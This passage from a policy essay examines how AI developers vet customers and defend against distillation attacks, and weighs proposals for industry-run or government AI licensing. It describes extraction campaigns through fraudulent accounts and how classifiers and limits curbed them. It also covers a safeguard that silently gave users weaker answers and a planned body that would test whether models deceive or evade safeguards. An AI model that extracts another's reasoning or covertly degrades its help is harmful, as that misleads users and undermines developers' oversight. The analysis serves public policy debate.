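The government can also overrule a developer that wants to grant access. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, about a week after releasing them, because of an export-control directive. Anthropic later restored Fable 5, and restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations once the government approved.

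### Google and Microsoft

When OpenAI introduced its checks, IT Brew (2025) reported that Google and Microsoft relied more on their customers' administrators. Google let an organisation's administrators control how its staff used the Gemini app. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, let customers set permissions through the system that already managed their employees' logins. The analyst Avivah Litan called OpenAI's method simpler but less suited to large companies, because it verified the organisation rather than each user.

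These controls help a company decide which of its employees may use a model. They do not show Google or Microsoft whether the company itself is honest, which OpenAI's check is meant to establish. Google's cloud service also sells access to Claude, and customers who want the safeguards on security work relaxed must apply to Anthropic.

### Copying through fraudulent accounts

The best-documented abuse of API access is distillation, or training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distil those models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

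That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate developer could easily exceed, so a per-account usage limit would have caught little of this. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies through network addresses, technical records and reports from industry partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Anthropic needed to see traffic from many accounts at once, which a one-off identity check does not provide.

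In September Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News. That is more than nine times the February total, though some of the increase may reflect better detection.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory. They named six companies and said the copying was at the core of those companies' development strategies. The companies had reached American models through the developers' own servers, cloud providers and resellers, some of which concealed who the customer was. A developer that checks only its direct customers will miss people who come through a reseller unless the reseller checks them too. The Campaign Registry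 has a similar weakness, because it depends on texting companies to monitor the senders they register.

The agencies' list also suggests that OpenAI's identity checks did not stop copying. OpenAI introduced the checks in April 2025, but the agencies reported copying from several later models. They said that by mid-2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from GPT-5.5. The checks may still have made copying slower or more expensive. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare models that required verification with similar ones that did not.

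### Why copying fell in October 2026

There is better evidence that other defences work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced early evidence on 12 October that new methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by about 90 to 99 percent. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). These tokens are the working that Claude writes out before it answers, which is especially useful for training another model.

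*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu 许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three defences. Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, partly by preventing API accounts created after 31 August from editing the record of earlier exchanges. It used classifiers, programs that separate suspicious requests from harmless ones, to block attempts to extract the reasoning. It also set tighter usage limits for accounts that kept trying, and from 24 September it charged them for blocked requests. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

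None of these measures depends on knowing a customer's legal identity. The October results therefore support limiting what every customer receives and monitoring traffic closely, but they provide little evidence about know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Identity checks could still make bans more effective by making it harder for banned users to open new accounts.

Copiers may also have lost less than the fall in harvested data suggests. Anthropic used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to test models trained on Claude's output. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4 percent of the problems, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 percent. Copiers who lost access to the full reasoning could still have learned something useful from the summaries, though the scores do not show how well the models did before training.

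Anthropic warned that copiers could move to less protected models if other developers did not adopt similar defences. If copiers moved, Claude's figures would improve while total copying stayed about the same. The agencies recommended that American developers share information about suspicious activity, partly because copiers spread their requests over many services.

### Costs for small firms, foreign users and researchers

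Identity checks are a small burden for most customers. Anthropic once said that its check usually took under five minutes, and in July 2026 it described the Cyber Verification Program as free. The burden is mainly delay and paperwork, and it is much greater for people whose applications go wrong.

In the thread *Organization could not be verified*, a customer who had paid OpenAI $200 wrote that verification had failed with a passport, a driving license and a national ID, and that support had not replied to an email. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, the owner of a long-established business account complained that verifying a personal account first had prevented the business from being verified. The suggested remedy was to try a different ID or wait 90 days. In *Unable to reset the verification link*, a third customer had waited more than a month for a working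 link and was paying for access through a personal account instead.

Three complaints do not show how common such problems are, because people who pass a check in five minutes rarely post about it. But the business owner's trouble came from the rule, not a software fault, and under OpenAI's current policy, waiting 90 days might not help.

Some foreign users face extra limits. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries and does not offer Daybreak everywhere. Anthropic bars users in some countries from Claude altogether. These rules keep out some of the companies accused of copying, but also honest developers who live in the same places. The accused companies had the money and staff to get around the limits, which an independent programmer probably would not have.

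How much the checks restrict researchers depends on their work. Infosecurity Magazine reported that after the February campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for types of account it considered high-risk, including educational and research accounts. In cybersecurity, individuals can get only Defense Access, so an independent researcher who develops attack tools for authorised tests cannot get Red Team Access, however good their record.

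Anthropic also asks more of small security firms than of established ones. An established firm can support its application for Red Team Access with one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certifications, publish information about its services and show evidence of recent work. It must also meet the same security requirements as a large company, including background checks. These requirements are reasonable signs of a genuine business, but a new firm run by two experienced testers would spend its first year competing against firms with better tools.

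Anthropic at least publishes detailed criteria and target times, unlike the companies that review business texts. An applicant can see what evidence is missing and may qualify for a lower tier in the meantime. In the July version of the programme page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic also offered an appeal form. In the October version, it tells refused applicants to reapply and does not mention the form.

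### Users refused or downgraded by mistake

Anthropic said in July that it expected to decline some eligible applicants incorrectly and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked, but it did not estimate how often. OpenAI's guidance gives no refusal rate either, but it describes one clear mistake, in which a technical problem with Daybreak's verification led the company to remove access from some individual Blue users. OpenAI apologised but told them to reapply under its current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

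Filters affect far more people than applications for access do. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's general models block most cybersecurity work, including much that is lawful. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton's account of being blocked by Claude as a security tester, compares the vetting programme to a bank's know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Banks identify customers, work out what activity is normal for them and watch risky customers more closely. The comparison fits, but a security tester's normal work looks like a crime much more often than a bank customer's normal activity does.

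When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it expected the model's filters to trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. That figure includes justified blocks, so mistaken blocks should affect a smaller share of sessions. The filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying, so the rate varies widely between users. A biologist may trigger them every day, while a marketing copywriter may never do so.

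One of Fable 5's safeguards gave some users weaker help than the model could give, without telling them. Anthropic had described the measure in a 319-page safety document, but Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from AI researchers, and Anthropic apologised within days. In a statement quoted in *11th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), it explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because attackers can probe them more easily, while hidden ones can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. It called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to tell users every time a flagged request went to an older model, Opus 4.8.

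Three months later, the security agencies recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. This might hinder copiers more than a refusal would, because they would not know that their training data was bad. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get bad answers without knowing it, and so would have no reason to appeal. This could harm the customer more than a blocked text would, since they might act on the answers.

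According to Xu, Anthropic reports that its classifiers against copying wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. If that is a share of legitimate requests, a software company that sends a million a month could have up to 1,000 blocked by mistake. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that the company may also have to pay for the blocked requests. Twilio likewise charged its customers for texts that it blocked.

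Comparing the two versions of Anthropic's latest model is another way to measure how much safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened, so the safeguards lowered the score very little on this test. The result probably does not apply to researchers who work mostly on subjects the safeguards cover. *Claude Fable 5.2* says that Anthropic substantially reduced mistaken blocks in biology for the earlier Fable 5, but does not give a rate. Developers could make such claims easier to check by publishing separate error rates for security researchers, biologists and other affected groups.

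### The developers' case for screening

Developers have good reasons to screen customers themselves. A model that can find serious software flaws is useful to the people who maintain the software, but dangerous if attackers can use it. Project Glasswing helped uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic could not have safely offered the model used in the project to everyone, but withholding it entirely would have left those flaws for attackers to find.

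The law also requires some screening. American sanctions prohibit companies from serving certain people and places, and export controls can restrict access to particular models. A developer needs to know who its customers are to obey these rules reliably.

Developers also have information that nobody else has. They can test a model before its release and compare requests from thousands of accounts after it. A public agency would need the developers' data to do the same work, and would probably act more slowly than a company that can ban an account within two hours.

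### Customers who are also competitors

Developers have a conflict of interest because they compete with some of the customers they screen. The companies accused of distillation make rival models, so stopping them protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Anthropic argues that copied models are likely to lack the originals' safeguards, and that blocking the copiers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens, cost it meaningful revenue. Indian carriers, by contrast, were slow to act against spammers because they feared losing revenue. But a developer can give up a rival's payments more easily than an ordinary customer's, because the rival might use what it bought to take away far more business.

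The same conflict arises in cybersecurity. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. A security company building a competing product on Anthropic's vetted-access models needs separate approval for each product, and must describe how it works and who uses it. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts to the model. That restriction has a safety reason, because a vetted company could otherwise pass dangerous capabilities to unvetted customers. But the approval requirement also gives Anthropic advance knowledge of its competitors' products and control over when they can launch.

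Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has denied a security company access in order to protect its own products. Project Glasswing's first partners included large cybersecurity firms, and OpenAI gave Zscaler early access. Those firms are well known and could complain publicly if a developer cut them off. A small firm would find it harder to attract attention, and it would have to appeal to the company that refused it.

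## Proposals for industry-run AI licensing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's access checks cover only their own customers. In 2026 both companies and Google backed bodies that would set rules for every leading developer. The main disagreement is over whether industry or government should have the final say.

### Hassabis's standards body

The most detailed industry proposal came on 14 July from Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers and licenses the people who work in the business, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its members pay for it, and a federal agency,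 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose benchmark tests and update them regularly. Any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class, and its developer would submit it for review up to 30 days before release. The body would then test the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests.

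Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would then be licensing models, though Hassabis does not use the word. The rules could cover foreign models and those with downloadable weights, but would exempt models below the threshold, such as those from startups and universities. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

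Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money because the body would need to compete with developers for staff and pay for large-scale testing. A government office on civil-service salaries would struggle to do either. Tests updated every few months could also keep up with new models better than a statute could. He would put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board. He wants the body to eventually write tests that developers have not seen, since a company that helps write a test can train its model to pass it.

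The choice of threshold worries me less as a technical matter than as a commercial one.

Smaller companies tend to match the best models after a while, so the body would have to keep raising the threshold to keep them exempt. The large developers that paid for the body would gain nothing commercially if it did so promptly. A 30-day review would also hurt a startup with one product more than it would hurt Google. Hassabis does not specify how many board seats industry would hold, or who would hear an appeal from a developer whose model failed.

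### FINRA's record

FINRA's rules generally need the SEC's approval, and a broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. This supervision matters because the brokers' self-regulator has favoured powerful members before. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' profit on each trade high. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, was responsible for policing the dealers, but the SEC concluded in 1996 that it had failed to do so and had pursued small firms that irritated the dealers more eagerly than it pursued the dealers. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on supervision over five years.

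FINRA has also missed large frauds. A review that its board commissioned in 2009 found that examiners had not properly followed up warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme. But the SEC, a public agency, did no better. It was slow to stop the same fraud and missed Bernard Madoff's for years.

Outsiders can at least measure some of FINRA's results, because it publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used these histories and found that about 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of that group found work elsewhere in the industry within a year. The figures can't show whether FINRA works, because nobody knows how much misconduct there would be without it, but they suggest that an adviser can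 often keep a license after an offence.

An AI licensing body would have perhaps half a dozen members, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without losing much. The AI body would depend on each member for much of its budget and technical information, so it would have more to lose by failing a member's model.

### A version without a government supervisor

Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). That effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then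 told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to Li 李's Wallstreetcn article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

The three companies now plan their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would have no government oversight. The Authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. As of late September the companies had not settled who could join, how the Authority would enforce its rules, or whether it should run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models.

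Li reports that some in the industry fear the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. The founders do not expect it to cover most of these developers at first, so the developers may have little part in writing standards that later apply to them. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create one to answer public fears.

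The Authority could start without waiting for Congress, and common rules for reporting incidents would be useful even if nobody enforced them. But it could not stop a company that did not join from releasing a dangerous model, and without a supervisor like the SEC, nobody could make the founders change a rule that suited them.

### Amodei's regulator and the bills in Congress

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for AI, meaning a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day. The FAA certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. Amodei and Hassabis agree that only a small class of very capable models needs such treatment. They differ mainly over who should have the final word and how soon the rules should become binding.

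The best argument for Amodei's version is that a voluntary scheme covers only developers that choose to join, and the most careless have the least reason to join. A public agency also does not depend on membership fees, and a developer it refused could normally go to court. Critics can reply that officials may lack the expertise to judge the models, or may use licensing to reward political allies. Large companies would still have an advantage under public control, since Anthropic could handle the paperwork more easily than a newcomer.

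According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three proposals in Congress would create something close to Amodei's agency inside the Commerce Department, and all three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards licensing, because developers would need approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

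Schiff and Trahan would rely on independent verification organisations, so private firms would still make many of the judgments. The SAFE AI Act has the government test models directly, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues think that is a very long wait given the current pace of AI.

### The June 2026 order and the September accord

Federal policy has formally stopped short of licensing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of AI models before release. The National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer whose model qualifies gives the government up to 30 days of access before sharing the model with other trusted partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according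 to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The final text expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. In practice, however, Anthropic needed government approval to bring back Mythos 5 after the export-control directive. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Developers may therefore face something like a license without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

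On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to study the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

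Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a new regulator but came to support the accord, probably because it gives no outsider the power to refuse anything. Trump called it "morally binding". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing.

### Public duties and private auditors

Some states have made similar promises compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison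 Foerster.

Under an audit law, a developer can release a model without anyone's permission and answer for it later. A newcomer therefore bears little cost until it grows large, and no competitor decides whether it may start. The drawback is that an annual audit may come months after a release, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded its weights.

The value of an audit also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect accounting firms. If the industry's Standards Authority certifies AI auditors, developers would help decide who may audit them, roughly the arrangement Congress abandoned for accounting.

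Even an honest auditor may struggle with the work. AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

### Identity checks for computing power

Other proposals would control the computing power that training requires. Many developers rent it from cloud companies, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed KYC checks on those companies' customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The government would work with industry to set a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers, and would adjust it over time. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones to the government.

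Egan and Heim argued that these checks would be more precise than restricting chip sales. A government cannot easily recall a chip after export, but a cloud company can limit or suspend rented access at any time. The checks would also close a loophole through which foreign companies rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

A customer could still split its work among several cloud companies or hide behind a shell company. The scheme would also miss developers that own their data centres, including some of the largest developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell much of the world's cloud computing and also build AI models, so they could learn from the checks when a rival was preparing a large training run.

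The idea of checking cloud customers predates the paper. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity rules for foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers. President Biden added reporting on AI training in October 2023, days after Egan and Heim's paper appeared. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have covered American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the AI reporting but left the 2021 order in place.

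The government has since approached the problem through export controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. Data-centre operators will need to know who their customers are to tell whether the rule applies, so it encourages identity checks without prescribing a general KYC scheme. A public agency decides on the licenses, but the cloud companies hold the information about customers.

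### Who would control each scheme

| | Who writes the rules | Who decides cases | Who pays | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, under federal oversight | The body, with federal help on national security | Mostly industry | Not specified |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The Authority, which three developers are founding | Not settled | Probably its members | Not specified |
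| Amodei's agency | The government | The agency | Not specified | Probably the courts |
| June 2026 order | The White House and federal agencies | Federal agencies | The government, plus developers' own costs | Not specified, but developers may decline |
| September 2026 accord | The White House and the signatories | Auditors and company boards | The signatories | Nobody |
| Egan and Heim's KYC checks | The government, with industry | Cloud companies, then officials | Cloud companies and probably their customers | Not specified |
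| Illinois audits | The state | Auditors, then the state | Probably the developers | Probably the courts |

Appeals are the least developed part of most of these plans. A developer whose model failed a test would need a decision on its appeal within weeks, because its competitors would keep releasing their models.

### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to produce less usually break antitrust law, and courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that less competition makes products safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence that they had banned competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. Courts could also reject a safety defence of a slowdown that AI developers coordinated themselves, even if their safety concerns were sincere.

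On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They accused the companies of an illegal agreement, citing their leaders' public support for slowing AI development. The subscribers may look for stronger evidence in the companies' private talks about a standards body, which began before Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The companies could defend talks about how to test models much more easily than talks about when to release them.

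Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could shelter commercial deals that companies presented as safety measures. Guidance carries less of that risk because regulators could specify which exchanges they would not challenge, such as sharing incident reports. But it would not stop private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers from suing.

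Government supervision would offer more protection from antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wires to a Texas broker without notice, reasons or a hearing, and the Supreme Court let the broker's antitrust claim succeed. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to review them. If Congress gave an agency similar power over Hassabis's body, the body's members might receive similar protection. The developers' Authority would be unsupervised and so would lack that protection. If it denied a rival certification without a hearing, its position would look much like the exchange's in *Silver*.

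## What the messaging record implies for AI licensing

The table sets what each messaging scheme achieved beside who runs it.

| | Short codes | 10DLC | Call signing | India | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abuse** | No public measure | Text-scam losses kept rising, but nobody knows how much came through registered numbers | Calls to decoy lines fell, for reasons nobody could isolate | From 2021 to 2023, complaints fell 67% for registered senders and rose 43% for unregistered ones | Text scams fell 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory |
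| **Entry burden** | At least $6,000 a year in 2012 | About $62.50 for a small sender's first year | $450 to $97,500 a year | Fees that carriers set, identity checks and a template for each kind of text | A local company number and a licensed aggregator |
| **False blocking** | No rate, but Verizon refused NARAL | No rate | No rate | No regular rate, but perhaps 40% of password texts failed or arrived late in March 2021 | No rate, but unregistered clinics and scammers got the same label |
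| **Who writes the rules** | Carriers and CTIA | Carriers, with TCR designing the forms | The Governance Authority, alongside FCC rules | TRAI, with detailed codes from carriers | IMDA |
| **Who decides cases** | Neustar, CTIA and each carrier | TCR, vetting firms, texting companies and carriers | The Authority and its administrator | Carriers | The public registry |
| **Who pays** | Senders | Senders | Phone companies | Senders | Senders |
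| **Who hears appeals** | A private arbitrator | The companies that made the decision | The FCC, for revoked tokens | The carrier, then TRAI for some penalties | A public body, then the courts |

A check on who may use an AI model resembles 10DLC, because it has to sort many applicants at low cost. A license to build or release models is closer to the call-signing token, because established companies would be judging their competitors.

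### What a license costs a small rival

The American fees are regressive but small, and ATIS (2026) describes an influx of small providers into the token scheme once the FCC required every phone company to have its own certificate. The messaging record therefore shows that small entrants bear a proportionally heavier burden, but not that it keeps many of them out. AI testing would cost far more than $450, and a month's delay could matter more than any fee.

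*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why an established firm might welcome such a burden. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable at once, even if the rival survives, whereas a firm that cuts prices to drive a rival out loses money first and may never recover it. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

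In their model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. A new burden on the whole industry benefits the dominant firm if the price rises by more than that firm's own average cost. If the burden does not change what buyers want, and the dominant firm keeps its output steady, the price rises by the increase in the small firms' marginal cost multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 + *e* ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *f*))

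Here *s* is the dominant firm's market share, *e* measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, and *f* measures how sharply the small firms expand. If *s* is 0.8, *e* is 1 and *f* is 5, the multiplier is one half. A testing rule that added $1 to the small firms' cost of serving each customer would then raise the price by 50 cents, and the dominant firm would gain if the rule cost it less than 50 cents per customer.

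This motive hardly applies to the carriers' treatment of a hair salon, which does not compete with them. It applies better to Kaleyra, which owns the registry that rival texting companies must use, and better still to AI developers who license other developers. AEI, a think tank sceptical of regulation, argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb the costs of getting government approval more easily than a startup. The article accepts that Sam Altman was sincere about safety when he asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, though an executive can sincerely want a rule that also helps the company.

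The model predicts a weak motive if customers can easily switch to free downloadable AI, because *e* is then large and the price barely moves. Much of the cost of a license is also fixed, so a license may not raise marginal cost at all, although Salop and Scheffman note that higher average costs can drive small firms out or stop them entering. A standard that makes products more trustworthy can increase demand enough to leave consumers better off at a higher price. A license that burdens rivals therefore deserves close examination, but is not necessarily bad.

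### Capture when industry already runs the scheme

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Scholars call this regulatory capture, though Stigler's article never used the phrase (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The American airline regulator, for example, had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries also seek subsidies, fixed prices and limits on substitutes, as when butter producers wanted the government to suppress margarine. Licensed AI developers could have a similar interest in restricting downloadable models.

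Stigler also described three ways politics limits what an industry can get. Small firms have more influence over a political decision than over a market, public procedure is slow and expensive, and powerful outsiders demand a say. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest 3.8 percent.

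A private scheme can escape these limits. The token fee favours large companies, unlike the oil quotas, which favoured small ones. TCR can raise prices without holding hearings, and senders have no vote on its rules. The Governance Authority is a partial exception, because small carriers and competitors hold some of its seats. By Stigler's reasoning, incumbents might find an unsupervised AI licensing body more useful than a captured agency.

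A government licensor would face legal limits too. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may protect some model algorithms or outputs without ruling out regulation, and that an agency would also have to comply with administrative law. These constraints generally bind governments, not private bodies. A developer that the planned Standards Authority refused to certify would probably have to rely on antitrust law, which did little to help the short-code plaintiffs.

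According to ProMarket (2021), a publication on competition and regulation, Stigler's theory does not explain well why regulation begins or ends, since industries often oppose new rules. Meta's and Nvidia's opposition to an AI regulator fits that criticism. Another ProMarket essay says that Stigler "overclaims". The messaging cases don't settle the matter, but they contain more evidence of weak discipline than of deliberate exclusion. Nearly all the token revocations in 2025 were over fees or paperwork, and Indian carriers were reluctant to punish paying customers.

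Member funding cannot fully explain the leniency, because public bodies are often lenient too. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024) cites the federal register of clinical trials, where almost 55 percent of a sample of trials broke the reporting rules. Late reports could bring fines of thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them.

Still, an AI body with half a dozen paying members would probably be more lenient than the Governance Authority, which has 2,200 token holders and would be little affected by losing one.

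### What an identity check can establish

An identity check can be accurate and still let in an abuser, such as a robocaller that rents a number under its own name. In the summer of 2026, the providers that signed the most robocalls were still giving most of those calls an A-level attestation, the highest rating, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

The same problem affects AI access. A criminal with no record passes vetting, an honest customer may turn to fraud after approval, and a reseller may hide the real user. Intent is also harder to judge from a request to an AI model than from many scam texts, since a security tester and an attacker may ask for the same code.

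Knowing customers' identities is more useful after abuse than before it. Nearly all the robocall campaigns in the FTC's gateway letters stopped, because investigators could find the companies that carried the calls and threaten them. A developer that knows its customers can likewise ban a culprit permanently and identify them to the police. This works well against repeated fraud, where stopping later attempts is still valuable, but poorly against someone who needs to succeed only once.

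### Downloadable models and displacement

The best evidence that abuse moves to unchecked channels comes from India, although its figures combine calls and texts. People who misuse AI can move more easily than scammers, who still need another way to reach victims after leaving business texting. Someone refused by an AI developer can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it without anyone's permission.

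How much a refusal achieves depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on overall benchmark scores. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

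The estimates vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap.

Downloadable models often lack safeguards as well. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses, and the model refused none of them. Epoch AI found that the model's successor, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, for about $1,000 each.

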